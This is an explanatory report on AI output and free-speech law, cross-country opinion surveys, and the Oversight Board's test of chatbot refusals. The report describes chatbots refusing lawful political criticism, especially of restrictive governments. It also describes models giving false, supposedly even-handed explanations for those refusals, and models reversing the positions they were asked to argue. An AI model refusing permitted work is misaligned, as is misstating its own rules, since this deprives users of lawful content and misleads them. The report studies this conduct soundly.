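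xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). There appears to have been no decision on the appeal itself by early December.

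Minnesota argues that xAI cannot sue on its users' behalf over the state's nude deepfake ban and has no relevant First Amendment interest of its own, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026). If the courts agree, a user would have to bring the case. Few would, since the law doesn't penalise users and they may not know which images a filter would have let them make.

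In MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), Jeff Kosseff, a law professor and First Amendment expert, thinks xAI has strong arguments. He points out that the law applies even if the person in the image consented, covers satire of public officials, and counts the inner thigh as an intimate part. The law also imposes *strict liability*, which means a company can owe a fine even if it didn't know about the image and had tried to prevent it. xAI says Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against such images.

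The objection to strict liability comes from *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court reversed a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for possessing an obscene book under a law that didn't require proof that he knew what was in it. A bookseller who is liable for every page will stock only what he has read, so the public loses lawful books too. A company that runs an image generator would face a similar problem. If one forbidden picture in every million images slips through, the maximum fines average 50 cents per image, which is probably more than the company earns from one. It would therefore have a strong reason to block swimwear and medical drawings as well.

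Minnesota could reply that xAI's own program makes the picture, whereas a bookseller only stocks what others wrote. The Eighth Circuit may have to decide how much that difference matters. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can penalise it.

Requiring actual knowledge of each output would protect companies from almost all liability, because nobody at xAI sees a picture before the user does. Recklessness might be a more workable standard, since it would cover a company that knew its tool often produced such images and did little about it. The court's choice of standard would also affect rules on text, because a law that makes a company pay for every wrong answer likewise imposes liability regardless of what the company knew. But the court could decide the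 appeal on narrower grounds, such as xAI's delay or the absence of any mention of consent in the law.

### Article 19 and the European view

International law avoids some of the American puzzle because it explicitly mentions the listener. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty adopted in 1966, protects everyone's freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Aswad, 2026) concludes that this includes AI outputs. Someone who asks a chatbot a question is seeking and receiving information, and someone who shares the answer as part of her own speech is imparting it, so the freedom applies whether or not the model is a speaker.

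A government may restrict this freedom only if the restriction passes the three-part test. The United Nations Human Rights Committee explained its parts in General Comment No. 34 (2011):

- **Legality.** A law must set out the restriction precisely enough for people to know how to comply, and must not give officials unlimited discretion.
- **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. No other aim counts.
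- **Necessity and proportionality.** It must actually serve the aim, be the least intrusive means that would work, and not sacrifice more expression than the aim justifies.

Preventing people from believing false things is not on the list of aims. A government that wants to act against over-trust has to connect it to a listed aim, such as protecting the health of patients who might take a wrong dose. Much of what Wachter and colleagues hope to prevent, above all the slow loss of shared knowledge, would be hard to connect to any aim on the list.

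Most countries, including the United States, have ratified the treaty, but China has only signed it. The Human Rights Committee can criticise a law but cannot strike it down, so the test has less force than the First Amendment has in an American court. Aswad adds that companies should respect the same right in their own operations.

European constitutional law uses a similar test. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows limits on free expression that are "necessary in a democratic society". It also protects receiving information, and it attaches duties and responsibilities to the freedom. People can take their government to the European Court of Human Rights, which leaves states some latitude in setting limits.

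In *Speech without a Speaker*, Bassini (2025) argues that AI output can qualify as speech in Europe as well as in the United States. In his view, freedom of expression does not require a human speaker, even though copyright requires a human author. He reviews the usual reasons for protecting speech: it helps people fulfil themselves, supports democracy and advances the search for truth. These may apply only partly to machines, but a fourth reason, distrust of government control over what people may read, applies fully no matter who or what wrote the text.

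Bassini distinguishes *coverage*, whether the right to free expression applies, from *protection*, whether it defeats a particular restriction. If a US court finds that the First Amendment fully covers an output, it is likely to strike down a content-based law restricting that output. In Europe, a court that finds an output covered must still weigh the right against the reasons for the restriction, and the government may still win. European judges can therefore treat an output as speech without greatly reducing the government's power to regulate it.

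### One election rule under both sets of tests

Suppose a legislature enacts a one-sentence law, "A chatbot must not give misleading answers about elections." A chatbot might break it by giving 9 pm as the closing time for polling stations that close at 8, by predicting that the mayor's housing plan will raise rents, which economists dispute, or by writing a parody of the mayor's victory speech.

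An American court would probably reason as follows:

1. *Are the outputs protected speech?* If the court followed Salib, it would apply a weaker test and might save part of the rule. Suppose it decides that they are.
2. *What kind of limit is it?* The rule singles out elections, so it is content-based and strict scrutiny applies. It could easily become viewpoint-based in use, because officials who support the mayor's plan will be quicker to call the prediction about rents misleading.
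3. *Does an exception apply?* Fraud and defamation are exceptions, but falsehood alone is not. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein told Fortune that even lies in political speech have no exception. The Court has, however, said that states may forbid messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures (*Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky*, 2018).
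4. *Is the interest compelling?* Yes. People who arrive at a closed polling station lose their vote.
5. *Is the rule narrowly tailored?* No. It catches the prediction and perhaps the parody, and the state could instead require a link to the election office.
6. *Does it require fault?* No, so a cautious company would make its chatbot refuse every question about elections, including those it answers correctly.

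The rule would almost certainly fail in court. Haynes Boone's *As deepfakes proliferate, legal protections struggle to keep pace* reports that a federal judge struck down a California law on deceptive election material and that the state has appealed. A similar Minnesota law remains in force, but that is weak evidence that the rule would survive. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit found that one of the law's two challengers, who had labelled his fake video of Kamala Harris as parody, lacked standing to sue.

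Under the three-part test, the reasoning is shorter:

1. *Legality.* "Misleading" has no definition, and an answer can mislead by what it omits. Companies could not know how to comply, so the rule probably fails here.
2. *Legitimate aim.* The right to vote is one of the "rights of others", so the rule passes. It would fail if its real purpose were to spare the mayor embarrassment.
3. *Necessity and proportionality.* The government would have to show that milder measures do not work. Experiments suggest that telling people they are talking to an AI does very little, but they do not show this for sources, expressions of doubt or links to official information. A ban on all misleading answers also restricts far more than wrong closing times.

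In a 2017 joint declaration, the United Nations' expert on free expression and three regional counterparts reached the same conclusion about vague bans on "false news" in general.

A narrower rule would probably pass both sets of tests: "A provider must not knowingly or recklessly let its chatbot state a false time, place or eligibility requirement for voting." The public record establishes what is true, the harm is plain, and a company that tests its chatbot and corrects reported errors would face little risk of liability. However, the rule would not cover the prediction about rents.

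The tests give different results for rules between these two. A human-rights body could well accept a ban on realistic fabricated quotations from candidates, with an exemption for obvious parody, as protecting candidates' reputations and voters' choices. An American court would ask why defamation law isn't enough. A critic of Minnesota's election law makes this argument in MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025), saying that a state can act against fraud or defamation, but not against a whole category of content.

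### Whether over-trust justifies protecting listeners

The right to receive information seems to assume that listeners can use it sensibly. If people adopt most of the wrong answers a chatbot gives them, perhaps the government should be allowed to protect them.

Barthold replies that free-speech law presumes people can judge for themselves. He quotes Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in 1945 that "every person must be his own watchman for truth". Jackson's reason was that the country's founders did not trust any government to separate the true from the false. That reason concerns governments, so evidence about listeners barely weakens it. Even if Shaw and Nave showed that everybody fails every puzzle, an official would still be a bad person to choose the answers if he had an election to win.

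The presumption also has to cover human speakers, many of whom people trust too much. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, a policy message swayed readers about equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. If that influence is a reason to restrict such messages from chatbots, it seems to be a reason to restrict experts' messages as well.

Supporters of protecting users can answer that the law has never applied this presumption in every case. American courts let governments ban misleading advertisements, and patients can sue a doctor for bad advice. In both cases the listener usually cannot check what he hears, and the speaker profits from being believed. A company that sells a chatbot as an expert on medicines is in much the same position. One can also argue that the right to receive information exists because information helps people form their own views,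 so an answer that replaces a person's judgment has a weaker claim to protection. Bassini also worries that the press may become a weaker check on power if people trust ChatGPT more than professional journalism.

Neither side can win on the experiments alone. People were rather bad at spotting planted errors, but payment and feedback made them much better at it, so their judgment can improve. A court that asked for the least restrictive remedy could cite that result and tell the government to improve the conditions in which people judge AI outputs before removing any outputs.

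The protective argument is most convincing for checkable facts that a company sells as reliable, such as drug doses. A government can regulate these under existing exceptions, without claiming that citizens are incompetent in general. The argument is much weaker for the question about conscription, because to say that someone over-trusts an opinion, the government would need to know how much trust the opinion deserves, and it is usually a party to the debate.

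Over-trust has also entered American law through product liability. In *Garcia*, the plaintiff alleged that Google's employees had worried in 2021 that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text" of a chatbot. Judge Conway accepted that this supported a plausible inference that Google knew the product was defective. On this theory, over-trust is a foreseeable hazard that a manufacturer should design around. No official has to decide which statements are true, though a jury would still have to decide how much trust is excessive.

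A legislature might try to satisfy both sides by letting adults choose, for example with a default setting that blocks unsourced medical claims until the user turns it off. This could still be challenged under *Lamont*, in which the Supreme Court objected even to making people return a postcard to receive communist propaganda. But Lamont had to tell the government that he wanted the propaganda, which might well frighten a reader, while a user could change a setting on their own phone without telling the government anything.

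## How far countries disagree about acceptable AI expression

Opponents of content rules say that people disagree too deeply about religion, politics and insult for anyone to write a rule that suits them all. Surveys can test part of this claim, because pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries what they would allow others to say and AI to generate.

### What people in 33 countries would let AI produce

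The largest of these surveys comes from The Future of Free Speech, a US think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression. YouGov and its partners polled people in 33 countries in October 2024, more than 52,000 in all according to the journalist Angele Latham. *Who in The World Supports Free Speech?* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2025) scores each country's general support for free speech out of 100. The scores ranged from 54 to 88, with Norway at the top.

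In every country surveyed, fewer than half of respondents supported letting generative AI produce content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag, as the think tank's director, Jacob Mchangama, reports in FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*. No country showed widespread support for AI content that offends minorities. People objected most to deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, videos or recordings) of politicians. No more than 38% accepted them in any country, and the figure for the United States in Reason's *Survey* is 21.5%.

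People seem to hold AI to a stricter standard than they hold each other. Mchangama told Latham that most Americans would allow someone to insult the flag, but far fewer would allow AI-generated content that does so. The wording of the questions may explain part of this difference. The questions about ordinary speech concerned whether the government should be able to prevent it, while the AI question, according to The Wire, concerned what generative AI should be able to create. Someone can think a chatbot should decline to draw a burning flag without wanting a law against the drawing.

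Still, in every country except Taiwan, the most popular view was that governments and technology companies should both regulate AI-generated content, and 53% of Americans supported government regulation of it. The Future of Free Speech (2025) found that more people favoured leaving social media unregulated, or leaving it to the companies, than favoured the same for AI-generated content. The think tank campaigns against such restrictions, so it had little reason to exaggerate their popularity, except perhaps to raise the alarm.

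The 33 countries look surprisingly alike on these figures, but this helps supporters of content rules less than it seems to, because the question about religion concerned statements that offend the respondent's *own* religion. A Christian and a Muslim who both want AI to avoid such statements give the same answer but may want different outputs. Islam teaches that Jesus was a prophet and not the son of God, and Christianity teaches that he was the son of God. Some believers on each side find the other doctrine offensive, so a chatbot that had to avoid offending either could not explain this disagreement.

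A country's general support for free speech is also a poor guide to what its people would accept from AI. The Wire lists India, Hungary, Indonesia, Taiwan and South Korea as the most tolerant of political deepfakes, and Venezuela, Chile, France, the United Kingdom and Germany as among the least. But in general support for free speech, India ranks 24th and Indonesia 30th, while Venezuela ranks fifth and Chile sixth.

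Venezuelans are among the least tolerant of political deepfakes, but a significant share of them oppose any regulation of generative AI, according to Newsreel Asia's *Where Does India Stand in Free Speech Ranking?* (2025). One possible reason is that they don't trust their government to decide which videos are fake.

### Disagreement inside countries

A ten-country survey by the University of Oxford and the Technical University of Munich measured disagreement both between and within countries, though its questions were about social media posts, not AI outputs. Overall, 17% of respondents thought users should be permitted to post offensive content to criticise certain groups of people (Technical University of Munich, 2025). The share ranged from 9% in Brazil to 29% in the United States.

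An American was therefore about three times as likely as a Brazilian to accept such posts. But suppose a researcher picks two people at random and checks whether they gave different answers. For an American and a Brazilian, the chance is 0.29 × 0.91 + 0.71 × 0.09, or about 33%. For two Americans it is 2 × 0.29 × 0.71, or about 41%. So Americans disagree with each other on this question more often than they disagree with Brazilians. (Two Brazilians disagree only 16% of the time.)

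The same figures limit how much of the variation can lie between countries. If the average is 17% and every country falls between 9% and 29%, the variance (a standard measure of spread) between countries is at most (0.29 − 0.17) × (0.17 − 0.09), or about 0.010. The total variance of the yes-or-no answers is 0.17 × 0.83, or about 0.141, so at least 93% of the variation is among people in the same country.

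That percentage makes national differences look smaller than they are, because most of the variation in answers to a yes-or-no question is usually within countries. A threefold difference in tolerance would matter to a company that answers complaints in both countries, but large majorities in both would reject the posts, so a vote would have the same result in each.

Americans with different politics disagree about as much as Americans and people in other countries do. Reason reports that 76% of people who voted for Donald Trump would allow speech that offends minorities, compared with 54% of those who voted for Kamala Harris. Harris voters were slightly more willing to allow speech in support of homosexual relationships, by 83% to 78%. Opinions also change quickly. Among Americans aged 18 to 34, support for allowing insults to the flag fell by 28 percentage points between 2021 and 2024.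 Such a large drop in one age group may be partly noise, but a rule based on one survey could be out of date by the next.

Both of those figures for speech that offends minorities are far above the 29% of Americans who would allow offensive posts in the ten-country survey. This is most likely because many Americans don't want the government to ban such speech but don't want to see it on social media either. If so, part of the apparent disagreement about acceptable expression is disagreement about who should restrict it. That matters for chatbots because a company can make its model refuse a request even if no law requires it to.

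For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and score the replies. Some models' rankings shifted by several places depending on which region's scores the researchers counted. But participants chose their own topics, so people in different countries mostly rated different outputs, which may explain some of the shifts.

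In *D3CODE* (2024), by Davani and colleagues, more than 4,000 people in 21 countries judged how offensive they found sentences from a shared set of about 4,500, all in English. Judgments varied substantially by region, but raters' individual moral values, which differ among neighbours, also helped to explain them. The sentences came from comments people wrote online, so the study is direct evidence of what offends people in different places but only indirect evidence of what they would accept from a chatbot.

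### Where most people agree

Supporters of common rules can point to some content on which opinion is much less divided. In the ten-country survey, 79% of respondents wanted platforms to remove incitements to violence. Support was highest in Germany, Brazil and Slovakia, at 86%, and even in the United States it was 63%. Only 14% of respondents thought threats should stay online so that users could reply to them. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* reports that most people also want restrictions on defamation.

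People also broadly agree about some things that should be allowed. *Who Cares about Free Speech* (The Future of Free Speech, 2022), which uses the think tank's earlier survey of 33 countries, reports median support of 90% for allowing criticism of the government, 61% for allowing statements that offend religion and 43% for allowing statements that offend minorities. *Importance of press freedom, free speech and freedom on the internet* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that a median of 59% across 35 countries said it was very important that people can say what they want without censorship.

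If people apply the same views to AI, most would let a chatbot criticise a government but not incite violence. This agreement covers some of the most important outputs. However, people who agree about a category can still disagree about what falls into it. A chant that literally wishes death on a ruler may be a threat in one crowd and a routine slogan in another. The 16-point gap between the US and the overall figure on incitement is also not trivial.

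More seriously, the 33 countries surveyed include Turkey but not China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Cambodia, which are among the countries that punish political criticism most actively. Where there are figures for countries with restrictive governments, the public doesn't always seem to share its government's views. The Future of Free Speech found that people in India, Hungary and Venezuela want considerably more freedom of expression than they have. An apparent dispute between cultures may therefore partly be a dispute between a government and its citizens.

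### Six legal systems and an answer about Narendra Modi

Laws on AI expression differ more than these opinions suggest. In October 2025 the think tank The Future of Free Speech ranked the United States, the European Union, Brazil, South Korea, India and China by how well they protect expression through generative AI. The United States came first. South Korea came fourth, partly because its strict defamation laws have curtailed online speech, including AI-generated content. India, which came fifth, has no dedicated AI law, and the think tank fears that the older laws India uses instead will be enforced selectively and lead to lawful content being removed. China, as described earlier, makes companies test their models against a list of political prohibitions.

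The ranking places countries higher the more freedom of expression they allow. A South Korean who values reputation highly could accept every fact in it and still consider her country's defamation law a success. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the laws differ than that one of them is best.

In 2024 the think tank also tested six major chatbots with 268 requests on controversial but lawful subjects, such as transgender athletes in women's sport and the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the time, but only about 25% of the time when the think tank repeated its tests in 2025. The First Amendment did not change between the two tests, so American companies probably became more permissive by their own choice.

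According to The Future of Free Speech, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were the most restrictive models in 2025, and those of xAI, Meta and the French company Mistral AI were the most willing to engage. Besides refusing requests, some models reversed the position they were asked to argue. When researchers at Princeton University asked them to write social media posts against a particular viewpoint, they wrote posts in favour of it 22% of the time. A user who generates hundreds of posts at once may not notice the reversal and ask again.

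In India in February 2024, a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts characterized as fascist". The user posted this answer next to a more guarded one about Donald Trump. A government minister then said the answer about Modi broke India's information technology rules and its criminal law.

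Google replied that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics, and for much of 2024 it restricted what Gemini could say about Modi, as FIRE's article reports. In March 2024 the Indian government advised large platforms to get its permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to people in India. Two weeks later it dropped the demand for permission but still wanted companies to label such models as fallible.

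The government objected on grounds of reliability, but the answer was not obviously unreliable, since it reported an accusation that some of Modi's critics had made. The minister had a better point if his complaint was about unequal treatment, because a chatbot that discusses whether one leader is a fascist but avoids the question about another is taking a position of some kind. Google could have fixed that by having the chatbot discuss both leaders. Instead, it restricted answers about Modi, which removed the complaint but meant that Indians who wanted to know why critics call him a fascist had to look elsewhere.

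In the United States, a government that tried to punish Google for the same sentence about an American president would almost certainly lose in court. But the incident is weak evidence about what Indians in general find acceptable. In the survey eight months later, Indians were among the most willing to accept political deepfakes, which most of the world found much worse than a critical sentence.

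### The Oversight Board's test of political criticism

Google restricted its answers about Modi after a government complained. In July 2026 the Oversight Board published a test of whether models also avoid criticising certain governments when the question comes from outside those countries. The Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta owns both platforms and funds the Board through an irrevocable trust it does not control. It had no role in the research, which tested ten models, including one of Meta's.

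The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a simple procedure. In March 2026 the researchers sent each model seven requests:

- Two asked for political criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical poem.
- Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution was doing a good job, whether there were good reasons to support it, and whether there were good reasons to protest against it.
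- Two involved violence, asking for theoretical justifications for it and for a satirical poem that depicted or endorsed it.

The researchers chose five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each, they asked about a public office, a named person, a governing institution and the government as a whole. They made every request five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia. This produced 13,524 usable outputs.

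People labelled a sample of the outputs as refusals or not, and software trained on their labels sorted the rest. On a separate sample, the software agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time. An output that dodged the task, such as a "satirical" poem with no criticism in it, counted as a refusal. This makes the test harder to pass by evasion than China's test, which limits only refusals.

On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and poems criticizing the permissive jurisdictions and 34% for the restrictive ones. Refusal rates varied widely between models.

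| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, averaged | about 45% | about 66% |

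(The last row is a rough estimate, calculated from the overall averages and the other eight models.)

Three of the ten models had essentially no gap, so the gap is not inevitable in language models. Google made both a model that never refused and one that refused 30% of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions. A company-wide policy of obeying Thai or Chinese law would not explain that difference well.

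For the other kinds of request, overall refusal rates hardly differed between the two groups of jurisdictions. Models declined 41% of the opinion questions for both groups, and they declined 94% of the requests involving violence for the permissive group and 92% for the restrictive one. Companies in the United States and China therefore seem to have made similar decisions about violence, which fits the broad public agreement on incitement.

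When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to say that people should support permissive governments than restrictive ones, and they tended to cite human rights when they advised against supporting restrictive ones. But they were also more likely to say that there was no good reason to protest against restrictive governments than against permissive ones. Of the 232 outputs that said this about restrictive governments, 57% mentioned "risk" in the accompanying reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 that said it about permissive governments. Models that rarely refused had a disproportionate influence on these results.

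### False explanations for refusals

When asked for a flyer against the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro replied, "I am unable to generate content that critiques the King of Thailand". It added that it could not violate *lèse-majesté* laws, which make it a crime to insult royalty. Thailand enforces those laws, but Australian law lets people hand out such a flyer in Brisbane.

The test results showed that other explanations were false. When Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, it described a general rule against flyers that target world leaders and wrote, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro also said it did not produce content that critiques world leaders when it refused a flyer about China's president, Xi Jinping,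 but it produced every flyer the researchers requested about Trump.

The Oversight Board points out that a model's account of why it refused is not reliable evidence of the cause, but users have no particular reason to doubt it. Someone who is refused a flyer against Erdoğan will probably conclude that Anthropic has an even-handed rule about politicians. She would discover the mistake only if she asked for a flyer against somebody else, which few people would think to do. Users can therefore over-trust refusals as well as answers, because refusals often contain factual claims about the company's rules.

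### What the test can establish about causes

Board member Nicolas Suzor writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that the "clear implication" is that models are reflecting the speech restrictions of repressive countries. But the full study reports only an association between restrictive laws and refusals, and states that the researchers cannot determine the cause.

Some details make the law a less convincing explanation. Taiwan strongly protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive jurisdictions. Taiwanese law cannot explain that, but a model might well behave this way if it had learned to treat anything involving Taiwan as sensitive because of China's claim to the island. Turkey also enforces laws against criticising the authorities, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about Erdoğan while refusing every flyer about the King of Cambodia.

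Concern for users' safety may also explain the refusals. A protest flyer can get someone arrested in Bangkok, and several refusals mentioned the danger to people involved. The prompts did not mention Australia, so the models had no evident way to tell where the flyer would be used. They might have complied more often if the prompts had said the user was in Brisbane. This explanation would make the refusals less sinister, although an Australian with a lawful purpose would still not get a flyer.

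The researchers also chose only ten jurisdictions, and the two groups differ in many ways besides their laws. Their statistical analysis allowed for differences among individual jurisdictions but could not separate the effect of a law from that of other influences, such as frequent news reports about arrests. Liu and colleagues' experiment helps a little, because changing only the setting of a request to China made American models refuse more often.

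The Board tested the models through direct access, with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, so consumer chatbots may refuse more or less often than the models did in the test. Companies have since replaced several of these models. The AI companies that the Associated Press contacted about the study did not immediately reply (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*).

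### How one country's rules can reach users elsewhere

A country's restrictions could affect foreign users even if no company decided to obey them, because censorship changes the published text that models learn from. If most of the text about criticising the Thai king concerns prosecutions, a model may learn to connect a request for criticism with crime. Tang reports an example from the research on state media described earlier, in which ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that whether it is one depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots in this way, though they expect governments to try.

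Developers' own caution may add to the effect. The Oversight Board notes that many of them, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, instruct users not to break local laws. A model that has learned to respect local law but doesn't know where its user is may apply the law of the country mentioned in the request, such as Thai law for a user in Australia, even if nobody at the company decided that it should.

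The restriction can then spread through other companies' products. A bank, a school and a small software firm may all build tools on the same model. If the model won't produce criticism of the Saudi government, their tools may not either, and neither the organisations nor their users may know why. This may be hard to change, because removing a restriction a model has learned is often harder than adding one. People who download Chinese models can have the same problem.

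Social media companies can limit the reach of such laws. If Thailand orders a platform to remove a post about the king, the platform can hide it from users in Thailand and leave it visible in Australia. But a refusal a model learns in training applies wherever people use the model. To confine it to one country, the developer would need to make the model respond differently by location.

Permissive standards cross borders too. Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer in the test, and if it does the same for a user in Bangkok, the flyer could expose him to prosecution. The Thai government might see that as an American company imposing American ideas about monarchy, much as the Indian minister objected to Gemini. A single model used everywhere will conflict with some country's rules whether it writes the flyer or refuses. A good argument for writing criticism of governments is that human-rights bodies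 consider laws against it illegitimate and most people in the surveyed countries want it allowed. Surveys give much less guidance on whether a model should write a joke about a prophet.

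## Ways to set rules when cultures disagree

A chatbot has to respond when a user asks for a joke about a prophet or a king, even if people never agree on what it should do. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed five ways to set rules for such cases: a common minimum standard based on human rights, different versions for different countries, choice by users, rules written with the public, and required neutrality.

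Suppose a user in Brisbane and a user in Bangkok each ask an AI system for a satirical poem about the King of Thailand. Australian law allows the poem, but in Thailand insulting the king is punishable by up to 15 years in prison.

### A common minimum from human-rights law

In *Generative AI Developers Should Commit to Free Speech and Access to Information*, Calvet-Bademunt (2024) asks AI companies to base their content policies on international human-rights standards. Companies would apply the three-part test to their own rules, although the law does not require them to. His think tank, The Future of Free Speech, compared the policies of six chatbots with those standards and found their rules on hate speech and misinformation too vague and broad. For example, the chatbot Pi banned "content that may spread misinformation", which could cover almost any disputed claim.

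*In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression* (Anzabi, 2026) makes the same case to governments. In 2024 the members of the United Nations adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus, promising not to restrict information in ways that break international law. This is a good answer to the complaint that human-rights standards are a Western imposition, since governments everywhere have accepted them on paper.

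Countries that have joined the treaty, including Turkey and Thailand, have not agreed on how to read its terms. The treaty allows limits that protect public order, and a Turkish court cited public order when it blocked Grok content that insulted President Erdoğan in July 2025. Later declarations have not resolved the disagreement. Anzabi notes that the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a rights-based declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and that more than 90 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration in New Delhi a year later that attached no rights standards to its goals.

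Under human-rights standards, both users should fairly clearly get the poem, because the Human Rights Committee expects heads of state to tolerate criticism and has objected to laws against insulting them. Those standards cannot protect the user in Bangkok from arrest, though. A chatbot could warn him about Thai law and let him decide, which seems better than deciding for him or giving him the poem without a warning.

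Human-rights law is less useful when no government is involved. It is a reason for Thailand not to ban the poem, but a company that prefers not to write rude poems about anyone is not a state, and its users can go elsewhere. The argument for holding companies to human-rights standards gets stronger as users have fewer alternatives. Calvet-Bademunt worries most about a market in which a few companies shape what millions of people read and write.

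### Telling users when a law has shaped an answer

The Oversight Board accepts human-rights law as the minimum and adds transparency requirements. It wants AI companies to publish how they respond to government requests that affect outputs, from training to changes after release, and to adopt a public policy on demands that conflict with human rights. The Board also says users should get a notice naming the country and the restriction when a legal restriction, a company policy or government pressure, formal or informal, has caused a refusal or influenced an answer. It says companies should look for restrictions their models have picked up by accident and document the risks for businesses that build on the models.

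The Board has some reason to think notices can work. It made a similar recommendation to Meta about deleted posts, and in 2024 Meta began telling users whether a removal followed a government request.

A chatbot's refusal is harder to explain than a deleted post. When Meta removes a post at a government's request, the employee or program that acts on the request leaves a record. When a model declines to mock the king, there may be no request and no decision, only a tendency it learned from its training text. In that case, the company has nothing to report and cannot rely on the model's own explanation. Gemini 3 Pro's remark to researchers in Australia about *lèse-majesté* laws looks much like the notice that the Board recommends, but nobody knows whether those laws influenced the refusal.

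A trustworthy notice would therefore have to come from outside the model. If a company puts its Thai restrictions in a filter, the filter can record when it blocks something and display a fixed message. Companies can do this for restrictions they have chosen to apply. For restrictions that a model absorbed unintentionally, the best they can offer is probably regular testing like the Board's, which gives the public averages but doesn't explain to a particular user why they never received the poem they asked for.

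### Different versions for different countries

Localisation lets the two users get different outputs. OpenAI supports it, arguing that few countries can build advanced models themselves and that many governments want one adapted to their language, laws and norms. Its first pilot is a fairly harmless version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum.

OpenAI's policy has two tiers. Its "red lines" apply to every use of its models, including versions built with governments, and prohibit help with persecution, mass surveillance or the erosion of participation in civic life. Its promises about facts and notices apply only to OpenAI's own consumer products. If information is removed from an answer in those products, the chatbot must include a notice giving the type of information and the reason for removing it, without revealing the information. The chatbot must also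 identify anything OpenAI has added.

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), localisation should never override any rule stronger than a "guideline", the document's weakest kind of rule, "except as it relates to legal compliance". A government can therefore override stronger rules by passing a law, and OpenAI promises only to tell users when this happens.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, which summarises Semafor's reporting, a person involved in the United Arab Emirates project said one aim was for the special version of ChatGPT to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available there, with notices where Emirati law restricts an answer. A political line is hard to reconcile with a promise to leave the balance of facts alone, so much depends on whether the special version counts as one of OpenAI's own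 consumer products.

OpenAI has at least published a policy that people can hold it to. The Oversight Board found it unclear how generative AI companies in general handle conflicts between local law and human rights, or what principles they apply. Some rivals localise in practice by restricting their own service and not the model. Moonshot seems to have done this with financial questions that its Kimi model answered outside the company's service.

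Under OpenAI's policy, the user in Brisbane should get the poem. The user in Bangkok would presumably get a notice that Thai law prevents it, if OpenAI treats that law as binding on ChatGPT. He would know what was missing and could look for it elsewhere, which is better than getting a false excuse or a bland poem about the king's love of music. But localisation lets the government that the poem mocks decide whether its citizens can have it, and a government that dislikes the notice could ban that too.

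Location is also a poor guide to culture. A Thai royalist may live in Brisbane, and a British tourist in Bangkok may want a limerick about King Charles. Nationality is no better a guide, since fellow citizens often disagree.

### User choice within fixed limits

If neighbours disagree, a company could let each of them choose. Calvet-Bademunt suggests a minimum standard for everybody, plus filters that users control. He would also let the rules vary by product, so a tool that automatically posts comments on Facebook could have stricter rules than a private chat.

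In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI stressed customisation and the freedom to explore ideas "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against real harm. According to the Oversight Board, xAI aims to "maximize" users' control. Both companies still decide the fixed limits themselves.

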